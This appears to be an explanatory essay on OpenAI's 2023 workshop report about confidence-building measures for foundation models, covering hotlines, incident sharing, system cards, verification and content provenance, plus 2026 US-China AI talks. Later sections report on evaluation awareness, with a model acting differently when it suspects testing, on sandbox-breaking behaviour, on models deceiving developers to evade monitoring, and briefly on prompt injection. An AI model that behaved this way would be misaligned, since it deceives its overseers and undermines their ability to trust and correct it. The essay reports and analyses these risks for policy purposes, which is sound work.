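# OpenAI's 2023 workshop report on confidence-building measures for artificial intelligence

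## The workshop, its authors and the Cold War precedents

Confidence-building measures are steps, usually voluntary and non-binding, that make a rival state's conduct easier to predict and so lower the risk of a conflict that neither side wants. The United States and the Soviet Union developed the best-known ones during the Cold War. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) asked which measures of this kind could apply to foundation models, which are large AI models that learn from vast amounts of data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. For brevity, they also use the term for generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or code) and large language models such as those behind ChatGPT.

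The report is the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. Shoker and colleagues posted it on 1 August 2023 and revised it on 3 August. The workshop combined presentations with breakout groups, in which participants designed possible measures. Neither the proceedings nor OpenAI's page for them includes the date of the workshop or the number of people who attended, and neither detail seems to be public. Readers therefore cannot tell how many people held an idea that Shoker and colleagues attribute to "participants".

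### Who wrote it

The proceedings have 23 named authors with ten affiliations. Ten worked at companies: five at OpenAI, two at Anthropic, two at Hugging Face (which hosts openly available AI models) and one at Microsoft. Seven were at Berkeley, including one whom the author list places at the Risk and Security Lab. The other six were at policy institutes: two at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), two at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and one each at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Institute for Security and Technology.

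Sarah Shoker of OpenAI and Andrew Reddie, founder and faculty director of the Berkeley lab, led the work. Shoker ran OpenAI's Geopolitics Team, which, according to Lawfare, studied how artificial general intelligence would affect international security and global stability. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she recounts that she led the team for about three years, moved to two other teams and left OpenAI in June 2025.

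People from government took part in the workshop, but no author is listed under a government affiliation, and some participants chose to stay anonymous. No author is listed under a Chinese institution either. This gap matters because most of the measures have little value between rivals unless both agree to them, and the proceedings offer little direct evidence of what a Chinese official or company would accept. The authors also state that their claims do not represent the views of their employers, so having staff on the list did not commit OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft to anything.

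### Three Cold War precedents

*AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, traces confidence-building measures to the aftermath of the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted that war was possible, but because a nuclear war would be so destructive, each wanted to be sure that one would start only by deliberate decision.

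The first measure was the hotline, a direct link between the two countries' leaders. The two governments signed a memorandum to set it up in June 1963, less than a year after the crisis. Each leader could use it to explain what was happening and why, when the other side would otherwise have had to guess from the movements of forces. It guarded in particular against mistaking an accident or a misunderstanding for a deliberate attack.

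American and Soviet ships operated near each other at sea, and a captain facing a dangerous manoeuvre had to judge whether it was harassment or the start of an attack. The two countries began negotiating the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1967 and signed it in 1972. It regulated such manoeuvres, set up ways to share information about the presence of submarines and the movements of surface ships, and provided for regular consultation.

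The third precedent, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, involved many more countries and produced the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The conference brought the term "confidence-building measure" into diplomatic language, according to Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) paper with the same title as the OpenAI proceedings. The 35 participating states exchanged information about military activities, notified each other of them and allowed observers to attend. Troops gathering for an exercise can look much like troops gathering for an invasion, and advance notice and foreign observers help a neighbour tell the difference.

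Confidence-building measures such as these three arrangements are meant to influence what each side believes about the other, without taking away any weapons. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish them on this ground from arms control, in which states agree to forgo a weapon or some use of it.

The later record of confidence-building measures is mixed. China and India's agreements about their disputed border did not prevent fighting there in 2020, but Horowitz and Scharre think the agreements probably reduced the number of deaths, since both sides generally avoided using firearms. The United States and China signed agreements on naval and air encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between their forces continued. According to Puscas, when such measures fail, it is usually because a state implements only the parts it likes, deceives the others, or changes course when its domestic politics change.

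### The case for applying them to foundation models

Shoker and colleagues start from the problem of misperception. Governments lack perfect information about what their allies and adversaries can do and what they intend. They say the resulting errors played a prominent causal role in both World Wars, in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, and more recently in Iraq and Syria. This is a broad claim, and they do not argue it war by war. Their narrower evidence is firmer. Armed forces have repeatedly shot down civilian airliners by mistake, and several false alarms nearly caused a nuclear exchange.

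Foundation models, in their view, add new ways for this to happen. They define three, and credit the definitions to a 2021 article by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, *Leading in Artificial Intelligence through Confidence Building Measures*:

- **Accidents** are malfunctions of an AI system.
- **Inadvertent escalation** is the worsening of a situation because leaders or operators use an AI system inappropriately.
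- **Unintentional conflict** can follow when nobody is certain how an algorithm will behave, so that states cannot signal clearly to their adversaries and war becomes more likely even though no government intended it.

Horowitz and Scharre illustrate unintentional conflict with a hypothetical autonomous vehicle that fires on another country's forces. The attacked country's government must choose a response without knowing whether political leaders ordered the shot as a signal or the vehicle did something its commanders never wanted.

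The definition of inadvertent escalation is open to dispute. Puscas cites the same article by Horowitz and Kahn but uses the term for intentional actions that unintentionally cause an adversary to escalate. Under this definition, the operator may have used a sound system as its makers intended but misjudged how the adversary would react. Better training and clearer documentation might prevent inappropriate use, whereas a misjudged reaction calls for some way of talking to the adversary.

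Shoker and colleagues also mention the spread of weapons and interference with diplomacy. The participants concentrated on measures against three harms: human rights abuses, the proliferation of unconventional weapons, and escalation through misperceptions that foundation models make worse. In 2023 there was little direct evidence for these risks. Shoker and colleagues call them "nascent or empirically unconfirmed" and reason from incidents with older technologies. They could, however, point to growing military interest, since Palantir and Scale AI, two American software companies, were already offering AI platforms for defence customers.

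The report also argues that existing diplomacy does not cover foundation models. The main UN forum works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and its rules cover the weapons it identifies. A language model that summarises intelligence reports is not obviously a weapon, yet it can influence the course of a crisis. The forum has also been slow. Puscas notes that states had been discussing lethal autonomous weapons there since 2013, and by 2022 they had agreed on eleven guiding principles but no binding text. Slowness is a bigger problem than usual with foundation models. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, through safety evaluations and red teaming (deliberate probing for dangerous abilities or failures), so a treaty that lists specific capabilities could be out of date before it enters into force.

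Voluntary measures avoid some of these difficulties. Fewer parties need to negotiate, which saves time and money. A government that hesitates to stake its full credibility on a treaty may agree to a looser commitment. The parties can also drop a measure or revise it as the technology changes. A modest arrangement can grow into formal rules once it has built some trust.

Most of these advantages have drawbacks. If states can easily drop a measure, they can drop it in a crisis, when it matters. Horowitz and Scharre similarly point out that talks between armed forces are hardest to arrange when trust is lowest and the need is greatest. Puscas observes that making these measures voluntary has sometimes encouraged states to join, but has limited both implementation and the means of checking compliance. Shoker and colleagues present the measures as an accompaniment to the UN talks and do not claim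 that they can replace treaties.

The argument also depends heavily on separating a model's safety from its performance. States dislike revealing what their technology can do, so Shoker and colleagues propose that they share safety research instead. For example, the ability to explain nuclear physics is a capability, while declining to give the details of bomb-building is a safety mitigation. Companies can then share their work on safety without disclosing their work on performance. Shoker and colleagues note that commercial developers were already publishing safety tests and tools for tracing AI-generated media.

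It is doubtful that this separation fully holds in military use. Horowitz and Scharre considered a similar idea, in which states would share their methods for testing military AI, but noted that an adversary with better testing would field more reliable systems, which are more effective in war. They left open whether a rival's unsafe AI or its improved AI is the greater danger. The workshop's premise looks weaker the closer a model is to use in combat. It looks strongest for civilian safeguards, such as training a chatbot to refuse requests about biological weapons, because every government has a reason to want them to work.

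### Why companies are in and cyber is out

In the Cold War the parties to these measures were states, which owned the missiles and ships, but most developers of foundation models are not governments. A foreign ministry cannot disclose test results for a model it has never had access to, or watermark images generated by a private company's software. Shoker and colleagues therefore address their proposals to AI companies as well as governments. Reddie, Shoker and Walker (2023) call the inclusion of non-governmental groups essential for the same reason in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, their short summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

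This is probably the largest departure from the Cold War model, and it blurs the purpose of the measures. The proceedings distinguish confidence-building measures, which address risks between states, from domestic regulation, which governs the relationship between companies and consumers. But American companies could carry out several of the proposals entirely among themselves. If OpenAI and Anthropic tell each other about failures of their models, both may become safer without the Chinese government learning anything. The exchange builds confidence between states only if the information, or at least the assurance, also reaches the other government.

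The report leaves cyber risks out of scope. A footnote explains that cyber conflict already had its own body of work: the Tallinn Manuals, written by legal scholars on how international law applies to cyber operations; NATO's announcements on what counts as cyber war; and a UN expert group on the conduct of states in cyberspace. The authors thought the subject deserved its own forum. The report does not suggest that the risk is small, and it borrows freely from cybersecurity for models of incident response and joint exercises. Cyberspace is also a cautionary precedent. Horowitz and Scharre report that confidence-building efforts there made little headway, partly because governments could not agree on basic definitions and partly because the United States, China and Russia had no clear shared interest in restraint.

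### Earlier proposals for military AI

The idea of applying confidence-building measures to AI predates the workshop. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) argued that Cold War information-sharing arrangements could offer one model for managing the risks of military competition in AI. In January 2021, Horowitz and Scharre described many options and the drawbacks of each. The options included academic exchanges, openness about how armed forces test AI, visible markings on autonomous vehicles, areas closed to such vehicles, and an agreement among nuclear powers to keep launch decisions under human control.

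Their most developed proposal was an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the 1972 naval accord. It would set rules of the road for autonomous craft, especially at sea and in the air, and could also provide for advance information about deployments in disputed areas and a channel for consultation. One merit is that other navies could partly check compliance by watching how a drone behaves, even though they can't inspect its software from outside.

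Horowitz and Kahn's article came later in 2021. The workshop report cites it for definitions and for the point that measures can start small and grow. In 2022 UNIDIR opened a project on the subject with a framing paper by Puscas, which set out a plan to map the risks of military AI and then explore measures with governments and others. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence. A Multilateral Perspective* reports that the project went on to consult national representatives through a workshop and surveys.

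All of this earlier work was about military AI. Reddie and colleagues acknowledge that they build on it and hope to have added two things. They take a wider view of the danger, which includes the broad adoption of AI in civilian life as well as its integration into military systems, and they propose measures fitted to foundation models rather than general areas for cooperation on AI. The first claim seems fair, since a fabricated video or a chatbot's advice on pathogens can cause an international problem even if no military uses the software. They qualify the second by conceding that each of the six measures still needs a timetable, a division of roles between public and private bodies, and staff with clear authority to run it.

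### The six measures

The abstract of the proceedings lists six measures. The introduction lists seven, because it counts table-top exercises separately from red teaming. The proceedings sort the measures into four categories drawn from a list by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs: communication and coordination, observation and verification, cooperation and integration, and transparency.

| Measure | In brief | Section of the proceedings |
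|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Links set up in advance between rival governments | Communication and coordination |
| Incident sharing | Reports of failures, misuse and near misses | Communication and coordination |
| Model, transparency and system cards | Public documents on a system's uses, limits and test results | Transparency |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Records and hidden patterns that identify AI-made media | Transparency |
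| Collaborative red teaming and table-top exercises | Joint probing of models, and rehearsal of imagined crises | Cooperation |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Common data and tests for what models should refuse to do | Cooperation |

Shoker and colleagues warn that the categories overlap. They give observation and verification no measure of its own among the six, and discuss it under transparency alongside the publication of safety procedures, which is on neither list. Horowitz and Scharre had used an older classification by the scholar Marie-France Desjardins, which includes limits on military readiness and operations. The workshop's list has no measures of that kind. A government could adopt all six measures without giving up any model, weapon or deployment, which makes them easier to accept but also restricts how much they can reassure a rival.

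## Crisis hotlines and incident sharing

Shoker and colleagues propose hotlines and incident sharing mainly to reduce two kinds of confusion. In a crisis, people may not know whether a video, recording or message is authentic, and they may not know who authorised an act or whether a machine caused it.

As an example of doubtful content, Shoker and colleagues cite a deepfake, a video fabricated with AI, that spread on social media in March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Zelenskyy denied it the same day in a video of his own. Shoker and colleagues expect harder cases, such as an interactive deepfake that could hold a conversation with pauses in the right places, or a series of fakes released between real events so that together they form a believable false history. Labels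 on AI-made media might help the public recognise such fakes, but a government deciding whether to mobilise would want to ask the other government directly.

Because armed forces often use AI to support human decisions, outsiders cannot easily tell how much the operator and the software each contributed when something goes wrong. Often the people involved cannot tell either.

### Iran Air Flight 655

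In the main case in the proceedings, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. According to Shoker and colleagues, Aegis first misidentified the airliner as a military aircraft. It later identified the plane correctly, but the crew kept to the first identification. The commander of a nearby ship, the USS Sides, had worked out that the aircraft was civilian, but he trusted Aegis over his own judgment and did not tell the Vincennes.

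The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and cited in the proceedings, concluded instead that Aegis had worked as designed. The ship's recorded data showed that the system had correctly tracked the airliner, which was climbing throughout and transmitting a civilian code. The errors came from the crew. One operator reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators thought the most likely explanation was that the operator's equipment was still pointed at the airport the airliner had left, which military aircraft also used, and had picked up one of them on the ground. Others on board then wrongly called out that the airliner was descending towards the ship. The investigators concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data to fit an expected attack had probably played a major part.

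This difference affects the lessons Shoker and colleagues draw. One concerns overtrust, but the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to trust the system's readings more. Another, that people pick out evidence that suits their interpretation, fits the case well. The equipment's design probably contributed too, because the large displays did not show altitude and operators had to read it from smaller ones. Even the recorded data therefore do not let us attribute the error cleanly to either the crew or the equipment.

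Investigators also needed weeks to establish what had happened. On the day itself, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the aircraft had been descending and was outside the commercial air corridor. The investigators later found that both claims were false. If Washington had had a hotline to Tehran and used it that afternoon, it would have passed on false information in good faith.

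### How a hotline would work, and why a call may go unanswered

The proceedings contain little on how an AI hotline would operate. Participants noted that competing states could build on the military hotlines they already have. Shoker and colleagues add that a hotline can clarify red lines before anyone crosses them and, afterwards, clarify who or what was responsible.

If an air-defence system with an AI component locked its radar onto a rival's patrol aircraft without orders from the capital, someone would first have to notice and reach an official with the authority to call the rival government. This is harder than it was with missiles because a private company may have built the model. Its engineers may understand the fault before the defence ministry does, but they have no line to the rival government. The official would then need to reach someone who can hold back a response. The message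 can be short, covering what happened, the fact that no one ordered it, and what the government is doing about it.

A link set up in advance gives the recipient some assurance about the caller's identity, which will matter more if interactive deepfakes become good enough to impersonate a minister. The recipient can also watch whether the radar switches off. But it cannot check the central claim, that the software was at fault, because a government that had ordered the act as a probe would have good reason to say the same thing. A caller could make the claim more believable by visibly accepting a military disadvantage, such as withdrawing every system of the same type until engineers have found the fault.

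A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, and China's military, the People's Liberation Army, refused a hotline call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. The link existed, so the obstacle was not technical. Shoker and colleagues collect several explanations from researchers. Some thought that the Chinese military sees transparency as a disadvantage and believes that confidence-building measures normalise brazen behaviour. On this view, a hotline makes it safer for American forces to operate near China, which China does not want. Another researcher pointed to officers' incentives, saying that American officers prize avoiding escalation, while Chinese officers try to avoid being blamed for a mistake or having to bring the message to their leaders.

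Shoker and colleagues draw two conditions for success from this episode. The parties may need to share values about the risks of foundation models, and both may need to believe that confidence-building measures make unnecessary escalation less likely. The first condition seems too strong if it requires more than a common fear, since a common fear was enough for the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963. The second condition fits the balloon crisis better. Shoker and colleagues also warn that hotlines become more complicated with three major military powers, because one could gain by exploiting crisis communication between the other two.

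### The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up something close to what the workshop participants had in mind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September and discussed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft.

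Xi Jinping visited the White House later that week, and each government then published its own text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". Both texts include the channel, which is the most important point. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text does not use it. The difference may be only branding, but disputes over definitions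 have already hampered similar efforts on cyberspace.

Erica Lonergan (2026) argued in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, an article for the national security publication *War on the Rocks*, that the agreement is confidence-building rather than arms control. The dialogue and the channel would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between them, and they include no means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan therefore thinks it more useful to judge them by whether they reduce opacity and help rivals communicate. This seems right, and fairer than faulting the channel for not slowing the AI race, which it was never going to do.

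Whether it can do the more modest job depends partly on the workshop's two conditions. The evidence for one of them, shared concern about the risks, is moderately encouraging. Lonergan cites a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned of strategic miscalculation and escalation from military AI, and notes that in 2024 the United States and China agreed on the need for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But she adds that China also sees AI as a risk to the regime and the Communist Party, a concern the United States does not share. American officials were also wary of where the talks might lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

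The second condition, belief in the measures themselves, is harder to judge. China's government has now endorsed an incident channel in writing, which is more than its military's conduct in 2023 would have suggested. However, the military may not be the part of the government that answers a call. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the dialogue took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Trade officials meet often and have working relationships, so a call between them might well get through. But if the incident involved weapons, they would have to contact their own armed forces before they could say anything useful. A dispute over tariffs or chips could also interrupt the arrangement.

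Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covered the speech. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command, and he confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences.

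Stan noted that the White House had not defined an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear what notice each side would give the other. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* added that public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Leaving these details for later is risky. If an American company discovered that thieves had copied its most capable model, or that one of its AI agents had broken into computers abroad, officials would have to decide whether that was a "serious incident". An alert would warn China of a danger, but would also reveal a weakness and perhaps a capability. Without an agreed threshold, officials on each side will probably stay silent in such cases, and each side may then take the other's silence for concealment.

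The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue. The published results are thin, and the two sides describe them differently:

- **Trump** told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
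- **Bessent** said the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The interview is the subject of AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story.
- **The Chinese readout**, by 杨 and 王 (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, has Xi calling for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention military operations.

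The agreement on military decisions thus rests on the American account. Even if that account is accurate, the two sides agreed only on a principle. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Another country could hardly verify compliance from outside, since the result looks the same on radar whether or not the person pressing the button first read a machine's recommendation.

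Neither the Chinese readout nor the Reuters story mentions the channel. The readout does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, and the leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The channel therefore looks like a real political commitment, but no arrangements for running it have been made public yet.

### Incident sharing

Incident sharing is slower than a hotline call and involves more parties. Companies as well as governments would report what went wrong so that others could prevent a repeat. Aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity all depend on it. Shoker and colleagues give a naval example of a problem worth reporting. In 2017, the crew of the USS John S. McCain became confused by new touchscreen controls, and the ship collided with a merchant ship off Singapore, killing ten sailors. Any navy about to install similar screens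 would have wanted to know about earlier confusion of that sort.

Public collections of AI incidents already existed in 2023, such as the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They consisted mainly of journalists' investigations, so they were unlikely to include near misses known only inside a company. Workshop participants suggested a similar database for international security incidents caused by foundation models, perhaps focused on unusual vulnerabilities and behaviour that emerges without the developer planning it.

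The workshop did not settle what would count as an incident. Shoker and colleagues suggest a possible distinction between new, dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to manipulate users or design a biochemical agent, and large-scale misuse, such as a spam or disinformation campaign. The two call for different handling. A developer may be the only one to know of a new capability, and people who would misuse it could learn from a public report what is possible, so the developer should tell only a few trusted recipients. A misuse campaign usually touches several companies' products, and each company sees only a fragment, so sharing information widely and quickly does more good and reveals less that could be misused.

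The workshop also left open why anyone would report incidents, and how to ensure accurate reports while protecting intellectual property and users' privacy. To address accuracy and confidentiality, the proceedings list methods from other industries, including anonymised data, encryption, non-disclosure agreements, security audits and trusted third parties. They offer much less on incentives. They suggest that some sharing could begin with an informal meeting between companies that already know each other. A larger scheme might need a multilateral body to coordinate it, and participants compared this to the computer emergency response teams (CERTs) used in cybersecurity.

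A CERT receives reports of attacks and software flaws, helps the victims, and warns others who run the same software. It can often keep a flaw confidential until the maker has a fix ready. The comparison works well for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can fix a flaw for everyone at once. It works less well for models that anyone can download, because their developers cannot recall the copies and a warning may never lead to a fix.

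### Reporting rules since 2023

Lawmakers and companies have since answered some of these questions. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report incidents, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the companies that sign it. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an information-sharing agreement among its members, which were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

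| Arrangement | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Theft of or tampering with a model, or loss of control over it, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
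| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
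| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Other members | No public deadline |
| US-China channel | The two governments | "Serious incidents", so far undefined | Each other | Not public |

The two laws provide the incentive that the workshop's participants could not find. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and the EU can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, which partly protects trade secrets.

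The two laws define incidents more narrowly than the workshop did. Most of their triggers require that someone has already been harmed, which excludes many near misses. One exception is California's clause on deception, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Neither law treats a newly discovered capability as a reportable incident in itself. The industry agreement covers capabilities, but it is voluntary, and outsiders cannot tell how much the members share.

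The AI Act's reporting rules largely leave out military use, where the workshop's concern began, because the act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a defence ministry's model garbled an intelligence summary and forces moved because of it, the ministry would have no duty under the act to report the incident.

None of these arrangements provides for passing a report on to a rival government either. That would have to happen through the US-China channel, and the US government can only pass on what it knows. If a developer took the full 15 days California normally allows for reporting, its report would probably come too late to help anyone in Beijing trying to work out on the night of the incident whether an attack had begun.

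## System cards, verification, content labelling and published procedures

Shoker and colleagues also wanted developers and governments to publish information before something goes wrong, so that rivals have less to guess at. Hotline calls and incident reports mostly come afterwards. Shoker and colleagues were thinking of military failures. For example, a model that summarises surveillance data can add details that are not in the data, and an officer working fast may not notice. An adversary can also change a model's output by hiding instructions in text the model will read, a technique known as prompt injection.

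The workshop proceedings conclude that accurate information tends to promote stability, but some participants worried that better sensors could undermine it. Nuclear-armed submarines deter an attack because nobody can find them, and AI that helped sensors locate them would weaken that deterrent.

### System cards

A system card is a developer's public document on an AI system's intended uses, limits and test results. A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It described the model's cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model it had released. It also rated the risk of catastrophic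 harm from misaligned behaviour as low, up from very low, citing recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

A rival government can read a system card without access to the model, and it learns little that would help it build a copy. Shoker and colleagues see this as the attraction of the format. But they also argue that states can share safety work while keeping quiet about performance, and cards fit badly with that argument because they describe both. A Chinese official who learns from a card that an American company has built its best hacking model yet, and offers a less restricted version to vetted customers, is better informed and may well be more worried.

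The proceedings recommend that system cards for defence uses cover more than companies usually publish, including over-reliance (people trusting a system more than they should) and other risks in how operators and software work together. Outsiders could then interpret strange behaviour after an accident. The proceedings give the example of the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone that a 2021 report to the UN Security Council described as a lethal autonomous weapon used in Libya. Experts disputed the description, and the UN report did not establish whether a person had chosen the targets. A card could have described the drone's modes and how operators tended to use them, but experts would have needed the drone's own records to learn which mode someone selected that day.

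Shoker and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to system cards, which is that outsiders cannot check them. Cards often describe the base model, but the public gets a version trained further for safety, so a third party who repeats the tests may get different results. A state might also mislead its rivals by overstating its model's abilities to deter an attack or understating them to hide a lead. The proceedings therefore recommend backing cards with joint testing.

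AI models now undergo some outside checking, but it is limited. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR tested the model through Anthropic's programming interface, relied partly on information from the company, and assessed only abilities relevant to AI research. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it.

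Some disclosure is now required by law. Besides incident reports, California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report with each new model, and a system card can serve as that report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Signatories of the voluntary code for the most capable models also send the office a safety report, though the public may see only a summary.

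A rival government therefore has somewhat more reason to believe an American company's system card than it had in 2023. However, SB 53 lets developers redact passages to protect trade secrets or national security, which are the passages a rival would most want to read. Neither law requires a defence ministry to publish a system card for its own systems.

A newer problem is that an honest system card may still be wrong, because if a model acts differently when it detects a test, its good results may not carry over to real use. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

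Besides the suspicion the model voiced, Anthropic examined its internal activity during simulated conversations. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports these figures and objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. The complaint is fair, and it matters for confidence-building because a developer may now not know how far to trust its own results, whereas the worry in 2023 was that it might mislead its readers.

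### Verification

Verification means checking, by observation or inspection, that a party keeps its agreements. Shoker and colleagues write that the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty all include mechanisms for third-party verification. This is true of the last two. International inspectors visit declared chemical plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

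The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate or routine inspections. A state that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation. From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed.

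The error is unfortunate because biology is probably the closest of the three to AI. The same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, and outsiders can see little of what it does. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and ran a large secret weapons programme anyway. Instead of inspections, the convention has confidence-building measures, which are annual declarations about laboratories and disease outbreaks. Many states do not file them, and no international body verifies the ones that are filed.

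The proceedings also cite the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States and Russia had both left the treaty before the proceedings came out.

Verification requires something detectable, so attention has gone to hardware. Few companies can make advanced chips, and a large data centre needs a building and a power supply that outsiders can see. A trained model, by contrast, is a set of files that anyone who has them can copy without leaving a visible trace. American policy has therefore concentrated on restricting exports of chips and chip-making materials to Russia and China.

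Shoker and colleagues nevertheless thought hardware controls were not enough to prevent misuse. Better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same chips. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, can change what it does at a small fraction of the original cost. People can also rent access to a model online or download an open one. Denying a state new technology also does not change how it uses the technology it already has. Inspectors who counted every chip in a country could estimate how large a model it might train, but would not learn whether its air-defence system waits for a human decision before firing.

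The proceedings note that export controls are not necessarily confidence-building measures, which seems too weak. A government imposes export controls to keep a rival behind, without the rival's consent, and they probably make the rival less willing to open its data centres to anyone.

### Signed records and watermarks

Content labelling addresses the doubt about whether a video or message is authentic. There are two main techniques, and they fail in different ways.

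A provenance record is a signed history of a piece of media. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Sony and the BBC, maintains the standard that the proceedings discuss. When a camera or an image generator saves a file, its software computes a short code from the contents, and changing the contents would change the code. The software puts the code in a record, along with facts such as which model made the image, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. A viewer's software then recomputes the code and checks the signature. If the code matches and the signature is valid, the viewer knows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but not whether the picture is true.

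Shoker and colleagues, following the C2PA, call cryptographic links of this kind "hard" bindings. A watermark, a hidden pattern in the content itself, is a "soft" binding because it is easier to undermine. The names can mislead because a hard binding, though difficult to forge, is very easy to lose. Taking a screenshot or converting the file can strip the record, as Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns. A watermark can survive copying because it is part of the image or text.

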